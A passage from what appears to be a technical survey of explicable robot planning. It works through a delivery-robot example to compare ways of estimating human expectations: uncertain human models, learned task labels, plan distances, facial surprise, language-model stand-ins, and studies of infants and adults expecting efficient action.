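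Chakraborti and colleagues suggest annotated models for a robot that is still uncertain about M_h^R after learning it, and expect that the robot could often use the same planning techniques as before. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) mentions a related 2018 method that searches for explanations suited to several possible user models. The robot can similarly check in which of the possible models π passes the explicability test.

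Suppose the delivery robot is uncertain whether the human knows the true cost of narrow steps in the corridor, and whether they know it in the lobby. The table gives the cost of each route in the four possible models, with the gap in brackets. The probabilities are invented for the example.

| The human knows the cost of narrow steps in | Probability | Corridor | Lobby | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
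| neither | 0.30 | 4 (0) | 5 (1) | 7 (3) |
| the corridor only | 0.35 | 12 (7) | 5 (0) | 7 (2) |
| the lobby only | 0.25 | 4 (0) | 9 (5) | 7 (3) |
| both | 0.10 | 12 (5) | 9 (2) | 7 (0) |

The corridor passes in two models, and the lobby and the loop pass in one each, so no route passes in all four. If the robot requires a plan to pass in every possible model, it has no explicable plan, even though the human certainly expects some route. This rule protects the human from surprise whenever the true model is among those considered, but each additional doubt about the human's model makes the rule harder to satisfy.

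The robot could instead test plans against only the most probable model, in which the human knows about the corridor but not the lobby. The lobby route passes this test. This rule needs only one check, but it ignores the other models even when they are more probable together. Here, the lobby route has a 65% chance of surprising the human. The corridor route is less likely to surprise them, because the two models in which it passes have a combined probability of 0.55.

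A rule with a probability threshold adds up the probabilities of all the models in which a plan passes. With a threshold of 0.5 the corridor is explicable, and with a threshold of 0.9 no plan is. This seems the most sensible of the three rules if the robot's probabilities are reasonable, but it does not distinguish small surprises from large ones. The expected gap is 2.95 for the corridor, 2.35 for the loop and 1.75 for the lobby. The corridor is the most likely to pass but has the largest expected gap, because a human who knows about its narrow steps would find it very odd. To limit the worst case, the robot would take the loop, whose gap is never more than 3.

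With many doubts, the robot cannot solve a planning problem for each of the 2ᵏ models. The rule that requires a pass in every model turns out to need much less work when the doubts concern preconditions and effects and the costs are certain. The robot only has to build two models:

- In the most demanding model, every doubtful precondition applies and every doubtful effect goes against the robot.
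- In the most permissive model, no doubtful precondition applies and every doubtful effect goes in its favour.

A plan passes in all 2ᵏ models exactly when it is valid in the most demanding one and optimal in the most permissive one. A plan that is valid in the most demanding model is also valid in the others, at the same cost. Any lower-cost plan that is valid in one of the models is also valid in the most permissive one, so only that model needs to be searched for lower-cost plans.

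For example, suppose it is unclear whether the human knows that the Fetch must tuck in its arm before moving, or that it must lower its torso. The robot's plan of picking up the block, tucking, moving and putting the block down is valid in all four possible models. It is optimal in three of them, because a single "tuck" action achieves both preconditions. It is not optimal in the most permissive model, where the human knows neither precondition and expects the plan of cost 3.

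The delivery robot's uncertainty is about costs, so this method doesn't apply directly. But each uncertain cost affects only one route, so a route's gap is largest when the human knows the true cost of the narrow steps on that route but not on the others. Solving one planning problem per route is enough to find the worst gaps, which are 7, 5 and 3. For the rule with a set probability, the robot can estimate how likely π is to pass by drawing models at random according to their probabilities and counting how often it passes. With 100 draws, the standard error of this estimate is at most 5 percentage points.

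### Two ways to get the answer wrong

When the robot's estimate of M_h^R is wrong, it may judge a plan explicable even though the plan surprises the human. This happens if the estimate gives the plan a lower cost than the human's actual model does, or misses a better plan that the human has in mind. In the extreme case, the robot assumes the human knows everything it knows. It then uses M^R as M_h^R, so it always judges its own optimal plan explicable.

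Mistakes in the search cause the same error. If the planner misses the lowest-cost plan in M_h^R, or the heuristic is not admissible, a plan can pass that should have failed. Search mistakes cannot make the robot wrongly reject a plan, provided it simulates the supposedly lower-cost plan before relying on it.

Even a correct model of the human does not guarantee a correct prediction of their judgement. Chakraborti and colleagues gave 27 participants a map, told them that the robot's map might differ, and asked them to judge whether its routes were optimal. About a third of the time, participants asked for an explanation even though the route was optimal on their own map. The scoring encouraged this because participants lost 5 points for requesting an explanation and 20 for a wrong judgement, so they may have asked more out of caution than surprise. Chakraborti and colleagues also point out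 that people are not perfect planners.

The opposite error is to reject a plan that the human would have expected. This happens if the estimated model overstates the plan's cost, makes the plan impossible, or allows a better plan that the human believes will not work. Which error a modelling mistake causes depends on which plan it affects.

| Mistake in the robot's estimate of M_h^R | If it affects the tested plan | If it affects a competing plan |
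|---|---|---|
| Cost too low, or a precondition missing | a surprising plan may pass | an expected plan may fail |
| Cost too high, or a precondition too many | an expected plan may fail | a surprising plan may pass |

The same mistake can cause both errors at once. Suppose a colleague has told the human the robot's cost for narrow steps, but the robot still assumes the human doesn't know it. The robot rejects the loop, which the human now expects, and takes the corridor, which has a gap of 5 in the human's actual model. Its plan costs 12 instead of 7 and still surprises the human.

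## Estimating expectations when the human's model is hidden

Most people who watch a robot have never written down what they believe about it, so a planner cannot search their M_h^R and the robot cannot compute the cost gap. But the robot can collect people's reactions to plans. People can point out actions that puzzle them, answer questions about how a robot should behave, or look surprised. From this data, the robot can try to predict how someone would judge a new plan, even if it never learns what they believe.

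In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues divide explicable planning into model-free and model-based methods. Model-free methods learn people's judgements directly from examples. Model-based methods need someone to write down an M_h^R first, but they may also use people's judgements to learn how much departures from it matter.

### Labelling each action with a task

Zhang and colleagues, in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, assume that people understand a plan by dividing it into tasks. When a robot reaches out, grips a cup and lifts it, an observer sees a single task, picking up the cup. On this view, a plan is explicable if people can tell which task each action serves.

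To collect training data, people go through example plans one action at a time. For each action they choose one or more tasks from a fixed list, knowing only what the robot has done so far. If they cannot think of a task that the action might serve, they leave the label empty, which marks the action as inexplicable. (They also note which task they expect next, for a separate measure that Zhang and colleagues call predictability.) The score of a plan with N actions is

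θ(π) = (number of actions with a non-empty label) / N.

Their example is a rover on a small grid. It has to put a resource into an empty storage area and observe two marked locations, and the possible labels are "collect", "store" and "observe". The rover's first four actions might get these labels:

| Action | The observer's reaction | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest resource | expected | collect |
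| Load the resource | expected | collect |
| Move to a cell beside a marked location | unexpected, because the storage area is close, but it could lead to an observation | observe |
| Move back again | no apparent reason | empty |

Three of the four actions have a label, so the score at this point is 3/4.

To predict the labels for new plans, Zhang and colleagues use a conditional random field, a statistical model for labelling sequences. In its simplest form, it gives each possible sequence of labels y₁, …, y_N the probability

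p(y | x) = (1/Z) · φ(y₀, y₁, x₁) · … · φ(y_{N−1}, y_N, x_N).

Here xᵢ describes the i-th action and its circumstances, such as the facts that are true after it, how smoothly the robot moves, or how close the robot is to a person. The factor φ is large if the label fits the action and follows naturally from the label before it, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training adjusts φ to make the labels people gave the example plans likely. For a new plan, the robot computes the most likely labels and then the score. It can use the score to choose among finished plans or to guide its planner during the search.

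The score can be high for a plan that takes far too many steps. Every step of the delivery robot's loop brings the parcel closer to the office, so an observer may well label all seven steps "deliver". The loop then scores 7/7, the same as the corridor's 4/4, although the loop's gap is 3.

In their survey of neighbouring concepts, Chakraborti and colleagues object that people may be able to assign a task to each action in a plan they would not have expected. In the rover example, the third action surprises the observer but counts as explicable because the observer then finds a possible purpose for it. The labels show whether people can make sense of an action after seeing it, which is easier than expecting it beforehand. Chakraborti and colleagues also see an advantage in learning from people's labels, because the result can reflect how far ahead people can plan. The strict test, by contrast,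 assumes an observer who plans perfectly.

### Experiments with simulated and real observers

Zhang and colleagues first replaced the human labellers with a rule, to test whether a conditional random field could learn a labelling scheme at all. They generated random rover problems on a four-by-four grid and gave the rover hidden goals, which were extra places to visit that were unknown to the observer. After each action, the rule computed a plan from the new state to the goal the observer knew. If that plan was no shorter than the one before the action, the action's label was empty.

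Every action costs 1 in this experiment, so the rule is close to the strict test for single actions. As long as the remaining plans are optimal, an action increases the gap exactly when it does not shorten them. The only difference is that the rule also leaves the label empty when two tasks are equally plausible.

Zhang and colleagues trained their predictor on 1,000 plans with one to three hidden goals and tested it on 100 plans, raising the maximum number of hidden goals from one to six. The predicted scores were generally between 50% and 150% of the true ones, whether the rover had few hidden goals or many. They consider this effective, but the range is wide, since a plan with a true score of 0.6 could get a prediction anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9.

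A rough prediction may still be good enough for choosing between plans. In another experiment, the robot had 20 candidate plans for each known goal and chose the one with the highest predicted score. Its choices were more explicable than random ones, and the difference was significant except when plans had at most one hidden goal. But random choice is a weak baseline. Plans with fewer detours are usually shorter, so a robot that took the shortest plan might have done about as well.

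They also used the predicted score to guide a planner. The resulting plans were significantly more explicable than those of the ordinary planner in every trial. But the comparison included only problems where the ordinary planner's plan had a predicted score below 0.85, so the average gain over all problems would be smaller.

The experiment with people used a real robot that built towers out of blocks. Some blocks were heavy and had a higher action cost to pick up, but people could not tell them from the light ones. The human's mental model was therefore wrong about action costs, as it is for the delivery robot. In one problem, the robot's lowest-cost plan left a heavy block where it stood and put two light blocks on top of it. The more explicable plan moved the heavy block and used fewer actions, but its total cost was higher.

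For training, Zhang and colleagues wrote and labelled plans for 23 problems by hand, then renamed the blocks in them to produce about 15,000 samples. They tested the method on eight new problems, some with taller towers. Thirteen people recruited on campus watched videos of two plans for each problem, labelled every action and rated each plan's comprehensibility from 1 to 10.

| | The robot's cheapest plans | Plans guided by the learned labels |
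|---|---|---|
| Actions with a label | 77.8% | 97.3% |
| Average rating | 6.92 | 9.65 |

The plans differed significantly in both explicability scores and ratings (p < 0.001). The ratings matter more here because they suggest that the share of labelled actions tracks something people also notice about the plan as a whole. But Zhang and colleagues chose test problems in which plans were likely to be inexplicable. In the training set, the robot's optimal plan was also the most explicable one in 19 of the 23 problems, so the method would often have made no difference there. The list of tasks also had only one entry, "building tower", so participants were in effect deciding whether each action helped to build the tower, a much simpler judgement than the one in the rover example.

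### Distance from the plans people expect

In *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, Kulkarni and colleagues also learn from people's judgements of single actions, but they add a hand-built M_h^R. They treat this model's optimal plans as the expected plans. The robot measures how far its plan is from the nearest expected one and learns from people's scores how explicable a plan at that distance is.

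They combine three distances, which compare the actions in the two plans, the causal links between successive actions, and the sequences of states. If the plans reach the states s₁, s₂, … and s′₁, s′₂, …, and the longer plan has n steps and the shorter one m, the state sequence distance is

δ_S = (1/n) · [d(s₁, s′₁) + … + d(s_m, s′_m) + n − m],

where d(s, s′) = 1 − |s ∩ s′| / |s ∪ s′|.

Each distance picks up something that another misses. Suppose the delivery robot takes the corridor but waits once on the way, and that waiting neither needs nor changes any fact. Whether it waits at the start or just before the last step, the cost gap is 1. The distances to the plain corridor plan are as follows:

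| When the robot waits | Action distance | Causal link distance | State sequence distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first step | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Before the last step | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.4 |

An early wait leaves the robot one position behind at every later step, so no state matches. A late wait affects only the end of the state sequence, but it separates two otherwise consecutive actions, which removes one of the three causal links. It isn't obvious which plan an observer would find odder, or how much weight each distance should have.

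Kulkarni and colleagues use regression to predict a plan's score (the share of its actions that people mark as explicable) from the three distances. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, gave the best results. Its R², the share of the variation in the scores that it accounts for, was 0.90 for a simulated car and 0.75 for a delivery task. Ridge regression, which can only add up the distances with fixed weights, reached 0.54 and 0.31, so the score is probably not a simple weighted sum of the distances.

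Kulkarni and colleagues report these figures as the fit after training and do not report a separate set of plans for checking them. The figures may therefore overstate how well the models predict scores for new plans. The car model had 159 training samples and the delivery model only 40, and a random forest can fit small samples very closely without predicting new ones equally well. The regression never uses the cost gap, so we cannot tell from its results whether the gap would have predicted people's scores better than the distances did.

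### Building the human's model from a vote

For the car, 20 licensed drivers watched simulations of 40 plans, with four drivers per plan, and marked the actions. They also answered eight questions about how a self-driving car should behave. All 20 wanted it to signal before changing lanes, and 16 wanted it to stay in the centre of its lane otherwise. A modeller then turned the majority answers into preconditions, effects and costs. For example, the actions for speeding up and slowing down gained the precondition that the car is not edging to one side.

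The drivers split almost evenly, 11 to 9, on two questions, including whether the car should signal as soon as it starts to swerve from the centre of the lane. The modeller left both questions out of M_h^R, so the model contains only expectations that most of the drivers shared.

Even a clear majority does not guarantee a correct model. In the paper's tally, 15 drivers preferred that the car wait at a four-way stop until the intersection is clear, but according to the description of the model, most wanted it to go when its turn came. One of the two is presumably a mistake, but a similar mistake in the model itself would change which plans the robot treats as expected.

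For the delivery task, a domain expert wrote both models. A Fetch robot carried drinks, parcels and electronic devices on a tray. Carrying a drink and a device together saves a trip, but the drink might spill on the device, so M_h^R gives this action a higher cost. It is hard to say whether people would expect the robot to make separate trips or merely prefer it.

### Why the search cannot stop at its first plan

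To find explicable plans, Kulkarni and colleagues use what they call reconciliation search. At each step, it extends the partial plan that has the highest predicted score. It computes this score by comparing the partial plan with one that reaches the same state in M_h^R, so there is no plan to compare with if the human believes the robot can't reach that state.

When the search reaches the goal, it stores the plan but must keep searching, because a plan's share of explicable actions can rise after a bad start. Suppose one plan has two sensible actions followed by a puzzling one, and another has a puzzling action followed by nine sensible ones. The short plan scores 1 after each of its first two actions, while the long plan scores 0 after its first. The search therefore finishes the short plan first, with a score of 2/3, although the long plan would have reached 9/10.

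To guarantee the best score, reconciliation search must go through all plans below a chosen cost limit that never return to an earlier state, and there can be a great many of them. But it is an anytime search, so the robot has a usable plan early on and can stop whenever it runs out of time.

A search by cost gap could stop sooner. A partial plan's gap never shrinks as the plan grows, so if the robot always extends the partial plan with the smallest gap, the first one to reach the goal has the smallest possible gap. But the robot would need to know the lowest remaining cost in M_h^R for each partial plan, and it would have to trust the costs in a model built from a questionnaire.

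Kulkarni and colleagues compared the plans from reconciliation search with the robot's optimal plans in both domains. Ten people judged the car's plans for 13 new problems and gave the explicable plan a higher score in every problem. The explicable plan had a higher cost than the optimal one in seven problems and the same cost in the other six. In those six, the car could have been more explicable without raising plan cost by choosing a different optimal plan.

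In their example of a puzzling lane change, the car moves over in three steps and then switches on its indicator. In the explicable version, it switches on the indicator first. Both plans contain the same four actions, so the action distance between them is 0 and only the other two distances can tell them apart.

In the delivery task, nine people judged plans for eight new problems. They again scored the explicable plans higher, and they gave the lowest scores to plans in which the robot stacked cups on devices. Every explicable plan cost more than the optimal one here, because the robot had to make extra trips whenever it had drinks to deliver.

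### Learning which action comes next

Both methods learn from examples before the robot starts work. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) proposes a simpler model of expectations that the robot updates while it is working. A belief-desire-intention robot chooses plans from a stored library by matching them to its current goals and its beliefs about the situation.

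In their opening example, a user asks the robot to load the used cups on the table into the dishwasher. The robot is close to the table, but it drives to the dishwasher and opens it first, because it cannot open it with its hands full.

For each action a, the robot stores a set N(a) of actions the user expects to follow it. If the next action is not in N(a), the robot treats it as surprising, explains it, and adds it to the set. Developers can fill the sets in advance with common pairs, such as opening a door and then driving through it. If the sets start empty, the robot explains every pair of actions the first time it occurs. The robot can also keep separate sets for each user, because a visitor may not know why it is going to the kitchen, while the person who asked it to clean there does.

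This takes far less computation than solving a planning problem in M_h^R, but the robot can learn little about a whole plan from pairs of actions. Starting with empty sets, the delivery robot would give six explanations on its first trip around the loop, one for each pair of successive steps, and none on later trips, even though the user may still think the loop is a waste of time. The first step is the one that reveals the detour, but the algorithm as written never checks it because no action precedes it in the plan. A developer could fix this by adding an artificial "start" action. A harder case is a robot that drives back and forth between two rooms. After one round, every pair of actions is in the sets, so the robot would count its hundredth round as expected.

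The method also assumes that users need only one explanation to expect an action from then on. Wang and colleagues have not yet tested this assumption. They built a prototype in simulation but did not measure whether its sets match what users find surprising.

They did, however, survey 33 people to find out when users want an explanation. Participants read about up to six situations in a kitchen, rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted the robot to explain itself. Each additional point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62), which would raise a 50% chance to about 77%. The regression used 120 answers, and answers from the same person are not independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Still, surprise seems a reasonable trigger for explanations if the robot can detect it.

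### Detecting surprise in the observer

A robot with a camera might look for surprise directly. *Beyond Overt Reactions* (2026), a study of how people react to unexpected behaviour in a car's systems, partly supports this idea. It reports statistically different facial expressions when the system behaved correctly and when it did something unexpected. Surprise and confusion also differed from each other, for example in blinking, eyelid tightening and upper lip raising. This distinction could be useful because a confused observer may need an explanation, while a surprised one may understand the behaviour a second later.

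A robot may be unable to recognise surprise in one person at one moment, even when groups of recordings differ statistically. *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025) describes a system that watched people's faces during conversations with a robot and performed poorly at detecting when the robot had caused a misunderstanding. One difficulty is that the meaning of an expression depends on context. Someone who frowns while the delivery robot passes may be thinking about the robot or about an email.

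Facial expressions also come too late for planning, because by the time the observer looks surprised, the delivery robot is already on the loop and cannot turn back. The robot could still use the reaction as a training example. But a neutral face would be a poor sign that the observer had expected the plan, since they may not have been paying attention.

### Language models as stand-ins for the observer

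Researchers have also tried asking a language model what an observer would think. This would be much cheaper than a user study, and the robot could do it for every plan it considers. In *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo in this role. They wrote 20 situations, one for each combination of five settings and four kinds of behaviour, including explicability. They also put the situations to 100 people, with 20 people per setting.

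One prompt about explicability describes a four-by-four grid. The observer expects the robot to go down three cells and right two, but does not know that obstacles block the way. The robot goes right three cells, down three and left one. In the observer's model, the expected plan takes 5 moves and the robot's takes 7, so the correct answer is that the robot's plan is inexplicable.

Verma and colleagues call GPT-4's results on the plain prompts "extremely positive". But the prompt about the grid includes the path the observer expects and defines a plan with unnecessary actions as inexplicable, so GPT-4 only had to compare two paths. A robot that doesn't know the human's model could not write such a prompt, because the expected path is what it needs to find out.

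Verma and colleagues then changed the prompts in ways that should not have confused anyone who understood the situation:

- They added irrelevant information, such as a label on the robot that the observer could not read. GPT-4's accuracy dropped for all four kinds of behaviour.
- They added that the observer could not see the robot, which made "can't say" the correct answer. GPT-4 got 1 of the 20 situations right.
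- They repeated the same prompt ten times, and GPT-4 switched between yes and no. The results they highlight come from the most random setting the system offers, so this test is less telling than the other two.

People did better with a video of a real Fetch robot. Of 20 new participants, 85% still judged its behaviour correctly when it had an unreadable label, and 75% chose "can't say" when the video was blurred. The video was about whether the robot revealed its goal, so it does not directly test judgements of explicability.

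Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?*, came closer to measuring surprise itself. They gave GPT-4 short descriptions of robot behaviour from earlier studies and asked how surprising each one was. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's, where 1 would mean that both put the behaviours in the same order. GPT-4 matched the level of surprise less well, sometimes giving the highest rating to behaviour that people on average found only somewhat surprising. A robot could use such ratings to pick the least surprising of several plans, but not to determine whether even that plan was acceptable.

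GPT-4 also tended to give the same rating whether a robot or a human performed the action. For behaviour that people judge differently depending on who performs it, the robot–human difference in GPT-4's surprise ratings had a correlation of only 0.03 with the difference in people's ratings. This is a serious weakness for estimating explicability, which depends on what people expect of a robot in particular.

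A version of GPT-4 that could process images described only half of the scenes correctly when given video instead of text. When a robot moved awkwardly or took an inefficient path, the description mentioned the robot's success but not the inefficiency. The model would probably not have identified the delivery robot's loop as a problem either.

These results are for models from 2023 and early 2024, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do. More recent work also gives reason for caution, though most of it covers other tasks. In *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (2026), language models fill in standard questionnaires about an interaction from the robot's side, and the subtitle refers to a "strangeness failure". That is worrying here because an explicability score should capture something close to strangeness. But the part of the work that used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a Nao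 robot had a sample of only four.

*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) compared GPT-4o with 30 people and found hints of bias and a lack of depth that kept the model from simulating them accurately. None of this recent work repeats the tests by Verma and colleagues with a newer model, so we don't know whether a current model's answers would reflect that the observer cannot see the robot.

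### What the methods estimate

The methods can give different results for the same plan because they estimate different things. The table shows the result each would give for the delivery robot's loop if the human expects the robot to take the corridor.

| Method | What it needs | What it estimates | Result for the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict test | a complete M_h^R | optimality in M_h^R | fails with a gap of 3 |
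| Task labels | example plans with labels | whether each action has an apparent purpose | may get the full score of 1 |
| Distances and regression | a hand-built M_h^R and people's scores | similarity to the expected plans | as far from the corridor as possible, like the lobby |
| Expected next actions | a record of earlier actions | whether each action is a familiar successor of the last | surprising on the first trip only |
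| Facial expressions | a view of the observer | visible surprise | unknown until the robot sets off |
| Language model | a description of the situation | how people would typically answer | depends on what the description includes |

Only the strict test shows why a plan fails, by identifying a better plan that the observer has in mind. Similarity to the expected plans is a reasonable substitute when people picture a particular plan and notice departures from it. It works less well when they don't care which of several equally good plans the robot chooses, unless the set of expected plans is complete. The absence of surprise is the weakest standard, because people stop being surprised by bad plans once they have seen them often enough.

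But a learned score can be right where the strict test is wrong. If people don't notice a shortcut in M_h^R, an optimal planner would still find it, and the plan they expected would fail the test. The robot can learn from people's labels and reactions that they accept that plan, without knowing why.

### Whether a crowd's score fits one person

Apart from the expected next actions and the facial expressions, these estimates mostly come from groups of people. Chakraborti and colleagues doubt that models learned from a crowd are useful for individual interactions, because people can differ widely in how they expect a robot to carry out a task. Most people expect simple movement to follow something like the shortest path, but they share no such standard for clearing a table or delivering drinks.

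Suppose 60 of the 100 people in the delivery robot's building think each of its steps has a cost of 1, and the other 40 know the true costs.

| Route | Gap for the 60 | Gap for the 40 | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Lobby | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Loop | 3 | 0 | 1.8 |

The lobby has the lowest average gap, so a robot that relies on the average would take it. But the lobby isn't optimal in anyone's model, so all 100 people would have expected a different route. A majority vote, like the one Kulkarni and colleagues used for the car, would choose the corridor, which 60 people expect. The other 40 would see the robot take the route they consider the worst.

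Comparisons between language models and people often check only averages. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reviews how researchers have validated simulated participants. One comparison correlated the model's ratings with people's average ratings, and another compared its average offers in bargaining games with those from real societies. A model can pass such checks and still be wrong about the particular person watching the robot. Wachowiak and colleagues point out that their models produce a single answer for each situation, while a group of people gives a range of answers.

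Expectations also change over time. Chakraborti and colleagues suspect that people need explicable behaviour less as they get used to a robot's quirks. Labels from people seeing the robot for the first time may therefore be wrong for someone who has worked next to it for a year. Wang and colleagues propose separate sets of expected actions for each user, which address both problems, though only for pairs of actions.

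A robot could also start from the crowd's data and use a few observations to find out which group a person belongs to. In the example, the robot only needs to know whether the person is aware that narrow steps cost it 3. If they are, the robot should take the loop, and if not, the corridor. It could find this out with a single question, whereas a larger sample of the same crowd would only make the average more precise.

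## Observers who do not expect perfect plans

The strict test treats the optimal plans of M_h^R as the plans a person expects. Chakraborti and colleagues note in their survey that almost all related work assumes a perfectly rational observer. This assumption holds only if people expect a robot to act efficiently and recognise the most efficient plan when they see it. Psychologists have good evidence that people expect efficient action, at least from simple figures moving across a screen. We have much less reason to think that people can pick out an optimal plan once a task gets complicated.

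### Infants expect the cheaper action

Infants cannot describe what they expect, so researchers measure how long they look at events. An experimenter repeats an event until the infant loses interest, then shows changed versions of it. If the infant looks longer at one new event than at another, this suggests that the infant did not expect it.

In 1995, Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues used this method with one-year-olds in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*. Liu and Spelke (2017), in *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, describe the design, which later studies share. Infants watch an agent jump over a barrier to reach its goal. The barrier then disappears, and the agent either jumps as before or goes straight to the goal. Infants who only noticed novelty would look longer at the straight path, because the jump is already familiar. The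 looking times suggest instead that infants expect the straight path. A comparison group first sees the agent jump when the barrier is beyond the goal, so the jump serves no purpose. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) summarises similar evidence from 9-month-olds and argues that infants can interpret actions this way before they attribute beliefs or desires.

Liu and Spelke point out that these results have simpler explanations. Infants may have a rule that agents move in straight lines when nothing is in the way, or they may learn during the experiment that this agent jumps only as high as the barrier requires. To test whether infants more generally expect agents to act efficiently, they showed 20 six-month-olds an agent that jumped over barriers 3, 5 and 6 units high. The agent then cleared a barrier of 1 unit with a jump of either 4.5 or 9.5 units. The infants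 looked at the high jump for an average of 16.2 seconds and the low one for 11.4 (p = 0.006), although they had already seen jumps as high as 9.5. In another experiment, the agent had previously jumped for no reason, and infants still expected the low jump when a barrier appeared, which is hard to explain as something they had learned from the agent's past behaviour.

These experiments are evidence that infants expect lower-cost actions, which is weaker than expecting optimal ones. The infants compared two jumps, one about twice as high as the other. The lower jump cleared the barrier by 3.5 units, so an even lower one may have been possible, though part of that distance may be the agent's own size. The infants could also see the whole barrier, so they had no false beliefs about the task, whereas a person watching the delivery robot does not know the cost of a narrow step.

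One result conflicts with the strict test's ranking of failures. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, a review, describes a study in which 6- to 8-month-olds watched someone reach for an object. The infants looked longer when the person moved other objects out of the way unnecessarily than when the arm snaked around an obstacle in a way no arm can. In the strict test, the impossible movement has an infinite gap and the wasteful one a finite gap. Adults know more about arms, so their ranking may well differ from the infants'.

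It is also unclear how far the expectation of efficient action extends to new kinds of agent. *Teleological Reasoning in 4-Month-Old Infants* leaves open whether this expectation is innate or learned from watching people act efficiently. If it is learned, someone who meets a delivery robot for the first time may be less confident that it will act efficiently than they would be about a person.

Looking times are also limited because they show a reaction to something the infant has already seen. In *Actions Seen through Babies’ Eyes*, 9-month-olds looked longer when an agent switched to a new goal, as if they had expected it to keep the old one. But their eye movements before the agent reappeared did not show that they expected it to go to the old goal's new position. The study is about goals, not costs, but the difference between reacting and predicting matters for explicability too, because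 a person may find a plan inefficient when they see it without having had a better one in mind beforehand.

### How adults infer goals from efficient movement

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested adults against a mathematical model. Participants watched a small circle move through a maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. The animation stopped partway, and they rated how likely each goal was. The model works backwards from the movement to the goal by Bayes' rule:

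P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) · P(goal)

The calculation of P(actions | goal) assumes that the agent usually takes actions that keep the cost of reaching its goal low. A straight move costs 1 and a diagonal move costs √2.

In some mazes, the circle had to pass a wall with a gap. If it went around the wall instead of through the gap, participants considered goal B less likely, because the gap would have been the shorter way there. When the wall had no gap, the same movement did not make B seem less likely. The participants were therefore comparing the circle's path with one it had not taken. An observer has to make the same comparison to notice that the delivery robot could have used the corridor.

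In the first experiment, 16 people rated 99 animations. The best version of the model, which allowed the agent to change its goal on the way, had a correlation of 0.97 with their average ratings. A version with a fixed goal reached only 0.82, because it could only treat detours as errors. People apparently found it more natural to conclude that the agent had changed its mind. Someone who gave the robot its goal has less reason to explain a detour this way, though they may still suspect that the robot is doing another task.

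The evidence that people compare whole paths is weaker than these correlations suggest. A simple rule, that the agent's goal is probably whatever it last moved towards, reached a correlation of 0.96. The rule failed mainly on trials where the latest moves fitted A and B equally well but the earlier path favoured one of them. In two of these trials, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B because the agent had gone around the wall. The rule and the full model made similar predictions for most of the other animations.

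A parameter β sets how strictly the model's agent follows the lowest-cost path. Baker and colleagues got the best fit with β = 2 in the first experiment and β = 0.5 in the second, in which 16 other people judged the agent's goal at an earlier point of a path they had already seen. A move that adds 1 to the total cost is about 7 times less likely than the best move when β = 2, but only about 1.6 times less likely when β = 0.5.

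Baker and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. Judging an earlier moment may be harder, and they had told the second group that scientists were unsure how these "aliens" decide where to go. If the instructions contributed, what people hear about a robot could change how efficient they expect it to be. Labeling a robot an "experimental prototype" might make the loop less surprising without changing anyone's beliefs about the loop's cost.

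### When the best plan is hard to see

Most tasks are harder to judge than the delivery robot's movement through its building, which can reasonably be modeled as a maze with one wall. Chakraborti and colleagues say it is less clear what an observer can work out in task planning than in simple movement. They suggest limiting how far ahead or how long the observer is assumed to think, and they found surprisingly little research on the question.

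For example, suppose a robot has to deliver parcels to three offices along a straight hallway. One office is 3 steps to the robot's left, and the others are 2 and 10 steps to its right. A plan with fewer steps is better, and the observer knows this. An observer who thinks only one delivery ahead expects the robot to go to the nearest remaining office each time.

| Order of deliveries | Cost | Gap |
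|---|---|---|
| Left, near right, far right | 3 + 5 + 8 = 16 | 0 |
| Near right, left, far right (always the nearest) | 2 + 5 + 13 = 20 | 4 |
| Near right, far right, left | 2 + 8 + 13 = 23 | 7 |

The optimal plan passes the strict test, but it surprises this observer at the first step because it begins by moving away from the nearest office. The plan the observer expects has a gap of 4, so it fails the test. The robot has the observer's model of the hallway exactly right but wrongly assumes that the observer plans as well as the robot does.

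Most people could work out the best order for visiting three offices. Ten offices can be visited in 3,628,800 orders, and no one watching a robot in a hallway would compare them all. Finding an optimal plan is PSPACE-complete in general, so an observer who always knew the optimum would need abilities that even computers are not expected to have. In a large task, an observer may have no particular plan in mind and only expect the robot to be reasonably quick.

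Studies of what people expect from robots in particular don't settle whether they expect optimal plans. In one of their 2020 user studies, Sreedharan and colleagues asked people to describe the path they expected a robot to take across a grid. The optimal path was a straight line, and 22 of 34 participants described one. The other 12 may have expected something else or misunderstood the question, which was meant to check whether they had followed the instructions.

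In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) showed 180 people a picture of one of three household robots, which ranged from an arm on a mobile base to a near copy of a woman. They asked each participant to write the explanations they would expect from the robot for ten chores. Most explanations referred to what the robot knew, wanted or perceived, and these were more common for the more human-looking robots. Few participants had the robot explain a choice between alternatives, such as drying clothes on a line "instead of using the tumble dryer, to save money".

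Judging a plan optimal means comparing it with alternatives, so this result gives little support to the idea that people normally think about robots in terms of optimality. But Kopecka and Such asked why the robot did a chore at all. Someone might explain why a robot made coffee without mentioning alternatives, and still object if it fetched the cups one at a time.

### The noisy-rational observer

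The usual reply to these doubts is to keep the human's costs but drop the assumption of certainty. A noisy-rational observer expects cheap plans to be more likely than expensive ones, with probabilities

P(π) = exp(−β · C(π, M_h^R)) / Σ exp(−β · C(π′, M_h^R)),

where the sum covers every plan π′ that is valid in M_h^R, and β ≥ 0. Invalid plans have probability zero. Dividing the numerator and the denominator by exp(−β · C∗(M_h^R)) gives the same formula in terms of the cost gap:

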